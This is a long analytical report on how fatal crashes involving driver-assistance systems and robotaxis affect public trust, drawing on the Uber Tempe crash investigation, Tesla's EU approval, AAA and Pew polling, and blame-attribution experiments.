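The two deaths became public while Tesla was trying to get the same product approved across the European Union. The Netherlands had approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, and nearly a dozen countries followed. The Dutch regulator kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how it assessed risks such as an unexplained stop.

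France and Germany were among the countries that pressed Tesla for changes, and France at first said it would oppose the system as it stood. The objections concerned speed and driver monitoring. Tesla had let drivers set the system to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. It cut this to 10%, tightened the monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). European officials, like the Chinese ministry, evidently thought names mislead drivers about what a car can do.

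The large countries then moved to supporting approval. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reported the German transport minister's support in October, and on 4 December his French counterpart said France would vote in favour.

The EU vote on Tesla's assisted-driving system is due on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counted 12 supporting states in late November, after Italy joined. The committee discussed the matter at two earlier meetings without voting, and the date of this meeting has moved twice, as Faisal (2026) explains in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. The European Commission was still asking for safety changes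 on 4 December, according to Matta (2026), in *Tesla FSD*.

Spillover from robotaxis has played little visible part in this dispute, because the objections were to Tesla's own product. The two American deaths also did not stop Germany and France from supporting approval within about three months of the news. Tesla has lost time, some features and a valuable name in the dispute, but it may soon have a market of 27 countries.

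### Can the driver absorb the blame?

The main reply to the spillover view is that people can blame a death at Level 2 on the driver, which leaves the technology's reputation largely intact. The Vallejo driver, for example, may still face charges.

The number of people using Tesla's Full Self-Driving has kept rising despite the deaths and a series of federal investigations, which fits this reply. On 4 December 2026 Tesla also began sending the software to some cars in China, where Xiaomi's crash had caused such alarm. But user counts leave out anyone who read about Vallejo and decided never to try the system, and growth might have been faster without the deaths.

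The Xiaomi case fits less well. Chinese law allowed the authorities to hold the driver liable, and Xiaomi's own data showed that she had taken her hands off the wheel. Orders still fell, and Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, promised that the company would take responsibility. American courts do not always place all the blame on the driver either. A Florida jury found Tesla partly to blame for a death involving Autopilot.

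Making drivers responsible also gives them a reason to leave the system off. In July 2025 BYD promised to cover accidents caused by its automated parking, and use of the feature rose from 21% to 93%, according to Gasgoo. The figures are BYD's, and a scraped bumper is a much smaller worry than a motorway crash. Still, the increase suggests that some apparent distrust of the technology is fear of paying for its mistakes. In May 2026 BYD extended a similar one-year guarantee to navigation on city streets, which its chairman, Wang Chuanfu, described as accepting Level 3 and Level 4 responsibilities at Level 2. The guarantee covers only drivers who follow the rules for using the system, so a driver who took her hands off the wheel, as the one in Tongling did, would probably not be covered.

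## The view that the damage is brief and falls on one company

Xiaomi's monthly orders fell by more than half after the Tongling crash, but Chinese buyers kept buying cars with driver assistance from other makers. Some people in the robotaxi business similarly expect that when a driverless car kills someone, the company responsible will suffer but use of the technology will continue.

There are good reasons to expect the damage to be brief and limited to one company. News coverage of a crash fades within weeks, while a robotaxi service runs every day, and someone who has taken fifty uneventful rides may trust that experience more than a headline. If investigators trace the death to one company's carelessness, rivals can argue that their own cars would have handled the situation safely. A regulator can also suspend one company and let the others keep operating, as California did with Cruise.

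The best evidence comes from Tempe, Arizona, where Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 and where Waymo now carries passengers.

### The crash of 18 March 2018

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was on its second lap of a test route, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., at a spot with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

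The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. At 44 mph the car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop, so there was time to avoid her. The software kept reclassifying her for most of that time.

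| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
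| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change and never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber can't have thought such crossings were rare, because it trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers.

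Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When an emergency called for very hard braking, the system waited, without warning the safety driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, the system slowed it only gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

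The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car's standard braking system would probably have saved Herzberg or at least reduced her injuries.

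### The safety driver and Uber's safety culture

With both braking systems held back, the safety driver had to prevent the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, placed low in the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road a lap earlier. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

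The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, but that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras inside the cars recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and fired nine of them. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety.

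The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's own actions as factors. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgment.

Most of these failings were Uber's own choices, which a more careful company could avoid. The exception is automation complacency, the NTSB's term for people's tendency to watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works. The board had already found that drivers relied too much on automation in two crashes involving Level 2 cars. Anyone who saw complacency as the lesson of Herzberg's death had more reason to worry about driver assistance than about a car with no human driver.

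### Arizona suspends Uber

Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. It had much to lose in Arizona, where it kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. The state had welcomed the industry with very light rules. Fortune (2018) reported that earlier that month the governor, Doug Ducey, had updated an executive order to allow cars with nobody behind the wheel.

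On 26 March, Ducey suspended Uber's right to test in the state. In a letter to the company's chief executive, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*, he called the police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming" and the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first.

He left the rules for other companies unchanged. Before the crash, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and it still did not in November 2019, when the NTSB criticized the state for this. This is very close to what the one-company view predicts, although Arizona was unusually friendly to the industry and had an interest in protecting it.

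Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In December it returned to public roads on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It had removed the one-second delay and now kept Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car from hitting her.

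### Uber sells its unit while Waymo expands

Investors still backed Uber's self-driving unit after the death. In 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). But in December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites a Reuters report that the sale valued the unit at only $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake.

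Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, list the death among several setbacks, including a damaging lawsuit from Waymo and the industry's growing recognition that driverless cars would take longer and cost more than expected. The unit was burning about $500 million a year, and investors had been pressing Uber for months to reconsider. The pandemic had also badly hurt Uber's revenue, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division*. The crash halted Uber's road testing for nine months and probably left it further behind Waymo. But the investors who agreed to the higher valuation in 2019 already knew about Herzberg's death, so it does not easily explain the later fall.

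Waymo announced driverless tests in Arizona in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* puts the first service area at about 50 square miles in the suburbs east of Phoenix. By May 2023 the service covered 180 square miles, including nearly all of Tempe, according to Waymo (2023). Waymo's *Largest autonomous ride-hail territory in US now even larger* (2024) reports that it reached 315 square miles in June 2024, and ABC15's *Waymo announces new East Valley coverage for autonomous vehicle passengers* reports an expansion to more than 350.

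So one company's fatal crash did not close the local market to a competitor. The effect on public opinion is less clear, because a taxi service needs only a minority of willing customers. Waymo could grow even if many Phoenix residents never regained their trust in self-driving cars. Surveys taken around that time found that trust fell. Herzberg's death may also have delayed Waymo's opening to the public until 2020, though the technology alone could explain the wait.

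### The damage in Congress

In Washington, the crash hurt companies other than Uber. The Senate was considering the AV START Act, which would create national standards for self-driving cars and let each carmaker sell more than 80,000 a year. Streetsblog LA's *Congress can't let self-driving car makers treat people as guinea pigs* (2018) reports that safety advocates, backed by dozens of organisations, pressed the Senate to put the bill on hold until the NTSB finished its investigation. By late April at least five senators had expressed serious concerns.

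The bill died in December 2018. Lent and Sharma (2019), in *Key Congressional Committees Appear to Revive Focus on Autonomous Vehicles Legislation*, attribute its failure partly to worries about privacy, safety and cybersecurity. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California had come out strongly against the bill in December 2017, before the crash. But according to Reason magazine, the crash made cautious senators warier and gave the critics' safety concerns more force.

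When the autonomous vehicle bill stalled in the Senate, it set back every developer, including those that had hurt nobody. A Tesla crash may have contributed as well as Uber's. Automotive Fleet's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill Stalled in Senate* (2018) linked the setback to two major crashes involving "Tesla and Uber self-driving cars", although the Teslas on sale at the time had only driver assistance. The stalled bill is the strongest evidence from 2018 against the idea that a death harms only one company, and the article's wording shows how easily people lumped the two technologies together.

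### Mawakana's prediction and the Guidehouse analysis

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has made the best-known prediction that the public will tolerate a death. At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, the journalist Kristen Korosec asked her whether society would accept "a death potentially caused by a robot" in a crash involving a Waymo, supposing robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. According to The Independent, Mawakana answered, "I think that society will." She added that the challenge was to make sure society set a high enough bar on safety and held companies to it.

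Daily Dot quotes her as saying that people at Waymo talk about "when" such a death will happen rather than "whether", and that the company plans for it. The site reports that many people found this callous.

Mawakana has an interest in being right, and her condition is demanding because the public can hold companies to a high standard only if it knows how their cars perform. O'Kane (2025) reported in *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* that she complained at the same event that other companies were not "telling us what's happening with their fleets". If a company that publishes little has the first such death, people may be unable to tell whether Waymo is any safer, and the damage could spread to Waymo.

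A study from the market research firm Guidehouse supports her optimism. Its title, *High-Profile Advanced Driver Assistance System Incidents Have a Minimal Impact on Industry Rollouts*, gives the main finding, and Guidehouse Research's *Despite Setbacks, ADAS and Robotaxi Rollouts Continue to Advance Globally* extends the point to robotaxis. Auto Service World's report on the study notes that Waymo was operating in five cities and planning to enter several more, despite reports to NHTSA of 47 injuries in incidents between 2021 and 2024, three of them serious.

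The number of cities reflects companies' decisions and is a poor measure of trust. Regulatory mandates in the United States and Europe also helped to spread driver-assistance features, so those features could become more common even if buyers had doubts. None of those incidents was a death caused by a driverless car. Guidehouse Research does not assume that the industry can cope with every incident, and it advises regulators to require backup hardware and software, and to have strict reporting rules in place before robotaxis arrive.

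### Why the next death could be different

When Arizona suspended Uber, no passengers lost a service, because Uber had stopped carrying them in its test cars four months earlier. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. Its regular riders could protect it, since they can judge the cars from their own experience and would complain if the service disappeared. But a serious software fault could affect every car in the fleet, and a regulator might then have to halt a service that many people rely on.

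The Tempe car also had a safety driver who could share the blame, unlike a driverless car. Prosecutors later charged the driver and not Uber.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, doubts that being somewhat safer than human drivers will be enough. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) after the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

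Waymo's own figures partly meet that test. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from past driving may not reflect the current fleet's safety. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits, including the reliance on remote staff. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has also argued that statistics alone won't win public acceptance.

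Reimer's standard is about expansion, and it becomes harder to meet as the fleet grows. A robotaxi fleet that was twenty times safer than American traffic as a whole and drove 10 billion miles a year would still be involved in about five deaths annually, and some would probably be its own fault. In 2018 the public had to recover from one death, caused by a company that had cut corners, and Waymo could present itself as the careful alternative. If Waymo's cars caused deaths every year, there might be no safer rival to take its place.

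## How far trust falls after a fatal crash and how long the fall lasts

Surveys show how most Americans felt about self-driving cars more directly than Waymo's growth around Phoenix does. Several researchers had asked about the technology before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and they asked again within weeks of the crash. They all found that opinion had worsened, but their results on how long the decline lasted are harder to reconcile.

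Most of these surveys ask about "self-driving" or "driverless" cars without naming a company or a level of automation, so an answer may reflect what someone has read about Tesla's Autopilot as much as anything a robotaxi has done. AAA asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one, while other pollsters ask whether the cars are safer than human drivers or how comfortable people would feel riding in them. Because the questions differ, a ten-point change on one doesn't necessarily reflect a larger shift in trust than a five-point change on another.

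### The first Autopilot death, in 2016

On 7 May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla using Autopilot, but the news came out only on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners had surveyed Americans about self-driving cars a few weeks before the news, and it surveyed more than 1,500 again in mid-July. According to Fortune, interest had dropped by about three percentage points, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten, from 71–76% to 81–85%.

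A difference of three points is small and could be ordinary sampling error, which would account for up to 3.6 points if each survey had 1,500 respondents and about half of them were interested. Boston Consulting Group, which surveyed people in three countries that July, also found no significant change from the year before. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car fell slightly, to 48% in the United States and 41% in Germany, and rose from 75% to 81% in China.

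AAA's surveys also found little change in people's fear of self-driving cars. In early 2016, 75% of American drivers were afraid to ride in one, according to Automotive Fleet. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that the figure was 78% in January 2017, which AAA described as unchanged. The first Autopilot death made the technology better known but put few people off it. One possible reason is that the victim had chosen to use the system, unlike Herzberg, who was a pedestrian.

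### Opinion before and after the Tempe crash

Many Americans were uneasy about self-driving cars before Herzberg's death. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that 54% of adults surveyed in May 2017 were at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles and 56% would not have wanted to ride in one.

AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reported that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% by the end of the year. When AAA asked again on 5–8 April 2018, less than three weeks after the Tempe crash, the share had risen to 73%. The increase was similar among women (73% to 83%) and men (52% to 63%). It was largest among millennials (49% to 64%), who had been the least afraid generation, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous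 Vehicle Slips* (2018).

AAA also found in April that 63% of adults would feel less safe near a self-driving car while walking or cycling. The late 2017 figure of 46% was for drivers sharing the road with one, so the two numbers don't show a 17-point rise.

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* reports two polls that asked whether self-driving cars were safer or less safe than human drivers. In mid-January 2018, 36% of 2,201 adults said less safe and 33% said safer. Between 29 March and 1 April, 50% of 2,202 adults said less safe and 27% said safer.

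The most useful study owes its before-and-after comparison partly to chance. Researchers led by Hagai Tapiro at Oregon State University had opened an online survey about automated vehicles around two weeks before the crash and kept it open until 30 April. They surveyed 1,409 American adults, some before Herzberg's death and some after. Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Vehicle Failure* that people's general impression of automated vehicles, trust in them, acceptance of them and sense of their safety all dropped significantly after the crash.

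### Is the rise from 63% to 73% more than sampling noise?

AAA interviewed 1,014 people in April 2018, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. AAA's announcement of its late-2017 result gives no sample size, but about 1,000 is a reasonable assumption because AAA interviewed 1,012 people in January 2017 (AAA, 2017) and 1,008 in January 2019.

When a random sample of n people gives a share p, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two separate samples, the squares of the two standard errors add up:

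√(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,000 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,014) ≈ 0.021

The standard error of the difference is therefore about 2.1 percentage points, and the 10-point rise is almost five times as large. If opinion had not changed, two such samples would differ by that much only about once in a million tries.

This slightly overstates the precision of AAA's surveys. AAA reported a margin of error of 4 points for the April survey, but a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. The difference probably comes from weighting the answers to match the population and from rounding. Taken at face value, the 4-point margin makes the survey about as precise as a random sample of 600 people. With 600 people in each survey, the standard error of the change grows to 2.7 points, and the rise is still 3.7 times as large. The true increase would then most likely lie between 5 and 15 points. Chance becomes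 a plausible explanation only if each survey was as imprecise as a random sample of about 165 people, far less precise than anything AAA reported.

Morning Consult's result is even clearer because its surveys were twice as large. The share of respondents who called self-driving cars less safe rose by 14 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Did the Tempe crash cause the rise?

Sampling noise can't explain the rise, but something other than the Tempe crash could have caused it. On 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, and its driver died. On 30 March, while Morning Consult was still collecting answers, Tesla announced that Autopilot had been on. In that survey 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash, and 40% had heard about the Tesla one. AAA's April survey also came after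 both deaths.

Neither pollster can say how much of the change came from each crash. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that such cases are often "lumped together" in the public's mind. If he was right, part of the lost trust in driverless cars came from a death involving driver assistance.

AAA's figures can also change sharply without an obvious cause. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose after Tempe. AAA said Americans were growing more comfortable with the idea of self-driving cars, which mostly restates the result. If fear was unusually low in the late-2017 survey for some unrelated reason, it would probably have been higher in the next one even if nobody had died. Kelley Coyner, who ran a company that helped communities plan automated transport, told Government Technology that such ups and downs usually came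 without an explanation. She called the April result "instructive" but "not conclusive".

The Oregon State survey is much less exposed to this problem because it compared answers from just before and just after the crash, leaving little time for opinion to drift. The comparison could still mislead if different kinds of people answered in March and April, though the researchers took account of age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport. The Mountain View death came soon after the Uber crash and may also have lowered trust, but the Uber crash came first and was better known, so it probably caused most of the sudden fall. The evidence that trust dropped sharply in March 2018 is good, but the evidence for how far it dropped is much weaker.

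### How long did the fall last?

Tapiro and colleagues found that general impression, trust and acceptance returned to their earlier levels about a month after the crash. Perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed, only six weeks after Herzberg's death.

AAA's next survey suggests a longer effect. In January 2019, ten months after the crash, 71% of respondents were still afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That was 2 points lower than in April 2018, a change well within sampling error, but still 8 points higher than in late 2017, which is more than sampling error would explain. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concluded that attitudes "have not rebounded".

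The two studies may be compatible, because fear of riding is closer to perceived safety, the one measure that stayed low, than to acceptance. Someone can think companies should be allowed to keep testing autonomous vehicles and still not want to ride in one.

But AAA (2019) also gave a simpler reading of its numbers in a fact sheet issued the same month, saying that feelings had "remained mostly unchanged" over the years, with nearly three in four Americans afraid. The 71% who were afraid in January 2019 was lower than the 75% and 78% in the surveys of 2016 and early 2017. It suggests lasting damage only when compared with the 63% of late 2017. The evidence that the effect lasted ten months therefore depends heavily on one unusually low survey result, while the evidence that trust recovered within a month comes from a single study that could not follow people for longer.

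### Fear of self-driving cars from 2019 to 2025

AAA changed its survey method in 2020, which makes it hard to tell from later surveys whether fear ever returned to 63%. The table gives the share of people who were afraid to ride.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | Old |
| January 2017 | 78% | Old |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Old |
| April 2018 | 73% | Old |
| January 2019 | 71% | Old |
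| January 2020 | About 60% | New |
| 2022 | 55% | New |
| January 2023 | 68% | New |
| Early 2024 | 66% | New |
| January 2025 | 61% | New |

In 2020, AAA switched from telephone interviews to a panel whose members mostly answer online, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns against direct comparison with earlier years. The share of people unsure whether they would trust a self-driving car rose from 7% in April 2018 to 28% in January 2020. This is probably because people find it easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer, and some who would once have said they were afraid now choose it. Over the same period, the share who would trust the car fell from 20% to 12%, which is evidence against a real recovery in trust. AAA's 2023 announcement, reprinted by Valdosta Today, rules out comparison with any survey before 2021.

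The 2022 figure can be compared with those for later years, and the biggest change came first. Fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023, 3 points more than the rise after Tempe, though no driverless car had killed anyone through its own fault. WTOP's *AAA* (2023) reports that Greg Brannon of AAA had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust, but pointed to high-profile crashes caused by "overreliance on current vehicle technologies". He meant driver assistance, since that was the technology people had in their cars. WTOP also mentions Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving, but that came in February, a month after AAA had finished its interviews, so it can't have caused the rise.

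Brannon's explanation is a reasonable guess. If it is correct, a carmaker that hopes to profit from distrust of robotaxis may be causing some of that distrust.

The Cruise crash of October 2023 had no visible effect on the level of fear in AAA's national survey. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported in March 2024 that fear stood at 66%, slightly below the 68% of January 2023. The crash was big news in San Francisco, but most people in the country had never seen a Cruise car. Fear was also already high, so fewer people could become newly afraid.

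By January 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid had fallen to 61%, with 26% unsure, according to InsideEVs. The 13% who would trust the car was still below the 15% that Kelley Blue Book reports for 2022. But AAA based the 2025 result on 888 drivers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so small changes from year to year mean little.

A separate series from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests the opposite over a longer period. Its researchers combined surveys from 2019 to 2025, kept one randomly chosen response from any household that took part more than once, and tested for trends. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined while comfort with fully automated subways and trains increased, a pattern that a general dislike of machines would not produce. Trains run on fixed tracks and rarely meet pedestrians, and people have had decades to get used to automated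 ones at airports. Automated cars also had several years of well-publicised crashes, but the series cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### American and British opinion in 2026

Most Americans still do not want to ride in a driverless car. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Pew asked a different question in 2017, so these figures do not prove that opinion has worsened since then.

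Gallup asked Americans about driverless vehicles in 2018 and repeated its questions in a more recent October poll. The share who regard the vehicles as the safest option fell from 18% to 13%, according to the Miami Herald, while the share who expect them to be common within roughly five years rose from 19% to 31%.

*Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), from the polling company YouGov, reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while consideration rose at a faster pace. Impression measures whether people feel positively or negatively about a brand, and consideration measures whether they would think of using it.

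A survey reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggested that Americans might be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up control completely. The article appeared on 1 October 2026, less than two months after the fatal Dallas crash involving a Waymo. If that death made people across the country less open to robotaxis, the effect was too small or too brief to stop a broader improvement. But police blamed nobody for the crash, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a Waymo were at fault.

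In YouGov's November 2026 study *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Safety is only part of the reason, since Britons fear job losses most, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. A perfect safety record would not remove distrust based on job losses, and a fatal crash might add little to it.

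### Why use can grow while opinion worsens

Different people could account for the fall in Waymo's impression score and the rise in consideration. In a hypothetical group of 100 Americans, 10 would consider taking a Waymo. The company opens in new cities, and 5 more begin to consider it because they now can. Meanwhile, 10 other people who had no view of Waymo read about its mistakes and come to dislike it. Consideration has risen by 5 points and impression has fallen by 10.

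Waymo's marketing may also have helped, though advertising can remind people that a service exists without making them like the company. Waymo launched its first national advertising campaign in June 2026, timed to the football World Cup, according to MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026).

Some people who fear riding in self-driving cars are apparently still willing to do so, or at least undecided. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that about 61% of drivers in AAA's January 2025 survey were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but only 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

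People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more positive about them. In Pew's survey, 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari, January 2026) reports that people in cities with Waymo were also more accepting than people elsewhere. Familiarity may well reduce distrust, but both comparisons exaggerate the benefit, because nervous people avoid robotaxis and companies tend to open in cities that welcome them. Living near the cars is not enough to make most people trust them. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed doubted that robotaxi services were safe, and only 5% had recently used one.

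Riders are also too few to change national opinion much. Pew found that 5% of adults had ever taken a driverless ride. Batur and Pendyala, who surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time, found that about 7% had. Suppose that a ride raised the chance of being very comfortable from 5% to 40%. If the share of Americans who had ridden doubled from 5% to 10%, the share of all adults who were very comfortable would rise by less than 2 points, which most surveys could not detect.

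Seven percent of American adults are already very comfortable with driverless cars. That is more than 18 million people, far more than today's fleets could serve regularly, so a robotaxi company would lose few bookings at first if a fatal crash reduced trust among the other 93%. But those people still walk, cycle and drive beside the cars, and they vote for the officials who decide whether the cars may stay on the road.

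## Whom people blame, and which level of automation they then prefer

Someone who distrusts driverless cars after a fatal crash may still want a car that steers itself while they supervise it, or may want neither. The choice probably depends on whom they blame for the death. If they blame a human who should have been watching, they can keep trusting driver assistance and resolve to watch more carefully themselves, but blaming the computer gives them a reason to distrust the one in their own car. Psychologists study this with invented crashes, in which they can replace a human driver with a computer without changing anything else.

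### When the human and the car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) told Americans about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake, and either could be a human or a computer. In Tesla's Autopilot, the computer is the main driver and the human is the second.

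In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between the human and the computer. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the computer less than the human.

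Human supervision also reduced the blame on the computer. On a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility, a computer driving alone scored 75.6, while one that made the same mistake under human supervision scored 59.5, about a fifth less. If real crashes work the same way, a carmaker will get most, but not all, of the blame for a death with driver assistance that a robotaxi company would get for a similar death.

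The tendency to blame the human more than the computer looks fragile. The gap was about 17 points in the first two experiments. It shrank to 11 when the researchers presented the story as a realistic newspaper article, and to less than 3 when they showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. In that last experiment, 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups still blamed the human more, but such a small gap would do little to protect a carmaker's reputation. This is consistent with what happened after the Tongling crash, when Xiaomi lost orders even though the driver had taken her hands off the wheel.

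Awad and colleagues still worried that the public would be too lenient with carmakers. They pointed out that after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the press focused on the distracted safety driver. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control. According to a review of earlier work in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), people hold humans less responsible as automation rises, but can still hold them partly responsible at the higher levels.

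Participants did blame the car more than the human in one situation, when the car overrode a person who was driving correctly. Automatic emergency braking can fail this way if it brakes hard for something that isn't there. A death from such a failure could damage public trust in one of the features drivers say they want most.

### When the computer causes the crash alone

Other experiments have found that people react more harshly to computers. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes work by Peng Liu, then at Tianjin University, on crashes in partly automated cars. Participants judged a crash more severe and less acceptable when the automated system caused it than when the human driver did, and thought the victim should get more compensation. This held whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu calls this "blame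 attribution asymmetry".

In one of these experiments, reported in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 325 Chinese participants read about a death in a car that a human was helping to control. On a ten-point scale, participants gave the automated system and its maker 7.92 for blame, while those who read that the human had caused the crash gave the driver 7.42. The difference is small, but it supports the spillover view, since participants blamed the technology even with a person at the wheel.

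Chu and colleagues also tested a fully automated vehicle, in an experiment with 259 Chinese participants. In the scenario, another vehicle suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. Participants rated blame at 5.24 for a human driver and 6.73 for a driverless vehicle. The other vehicle set off the crash in both versions, so people may also blame a robotaxi for a death when a court would find that it was involved but not at fault.

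Liu had suggested that crashes caused by automation make people angrier, which leads them to assign more blame. The newer experiment doesn't support this, because participants felt equally bad about both versions of the crash. The extra blame also isn't necessarily irrational, since the same software fault may be present in thousands of cars, while a human's mistake is limited to one driver.

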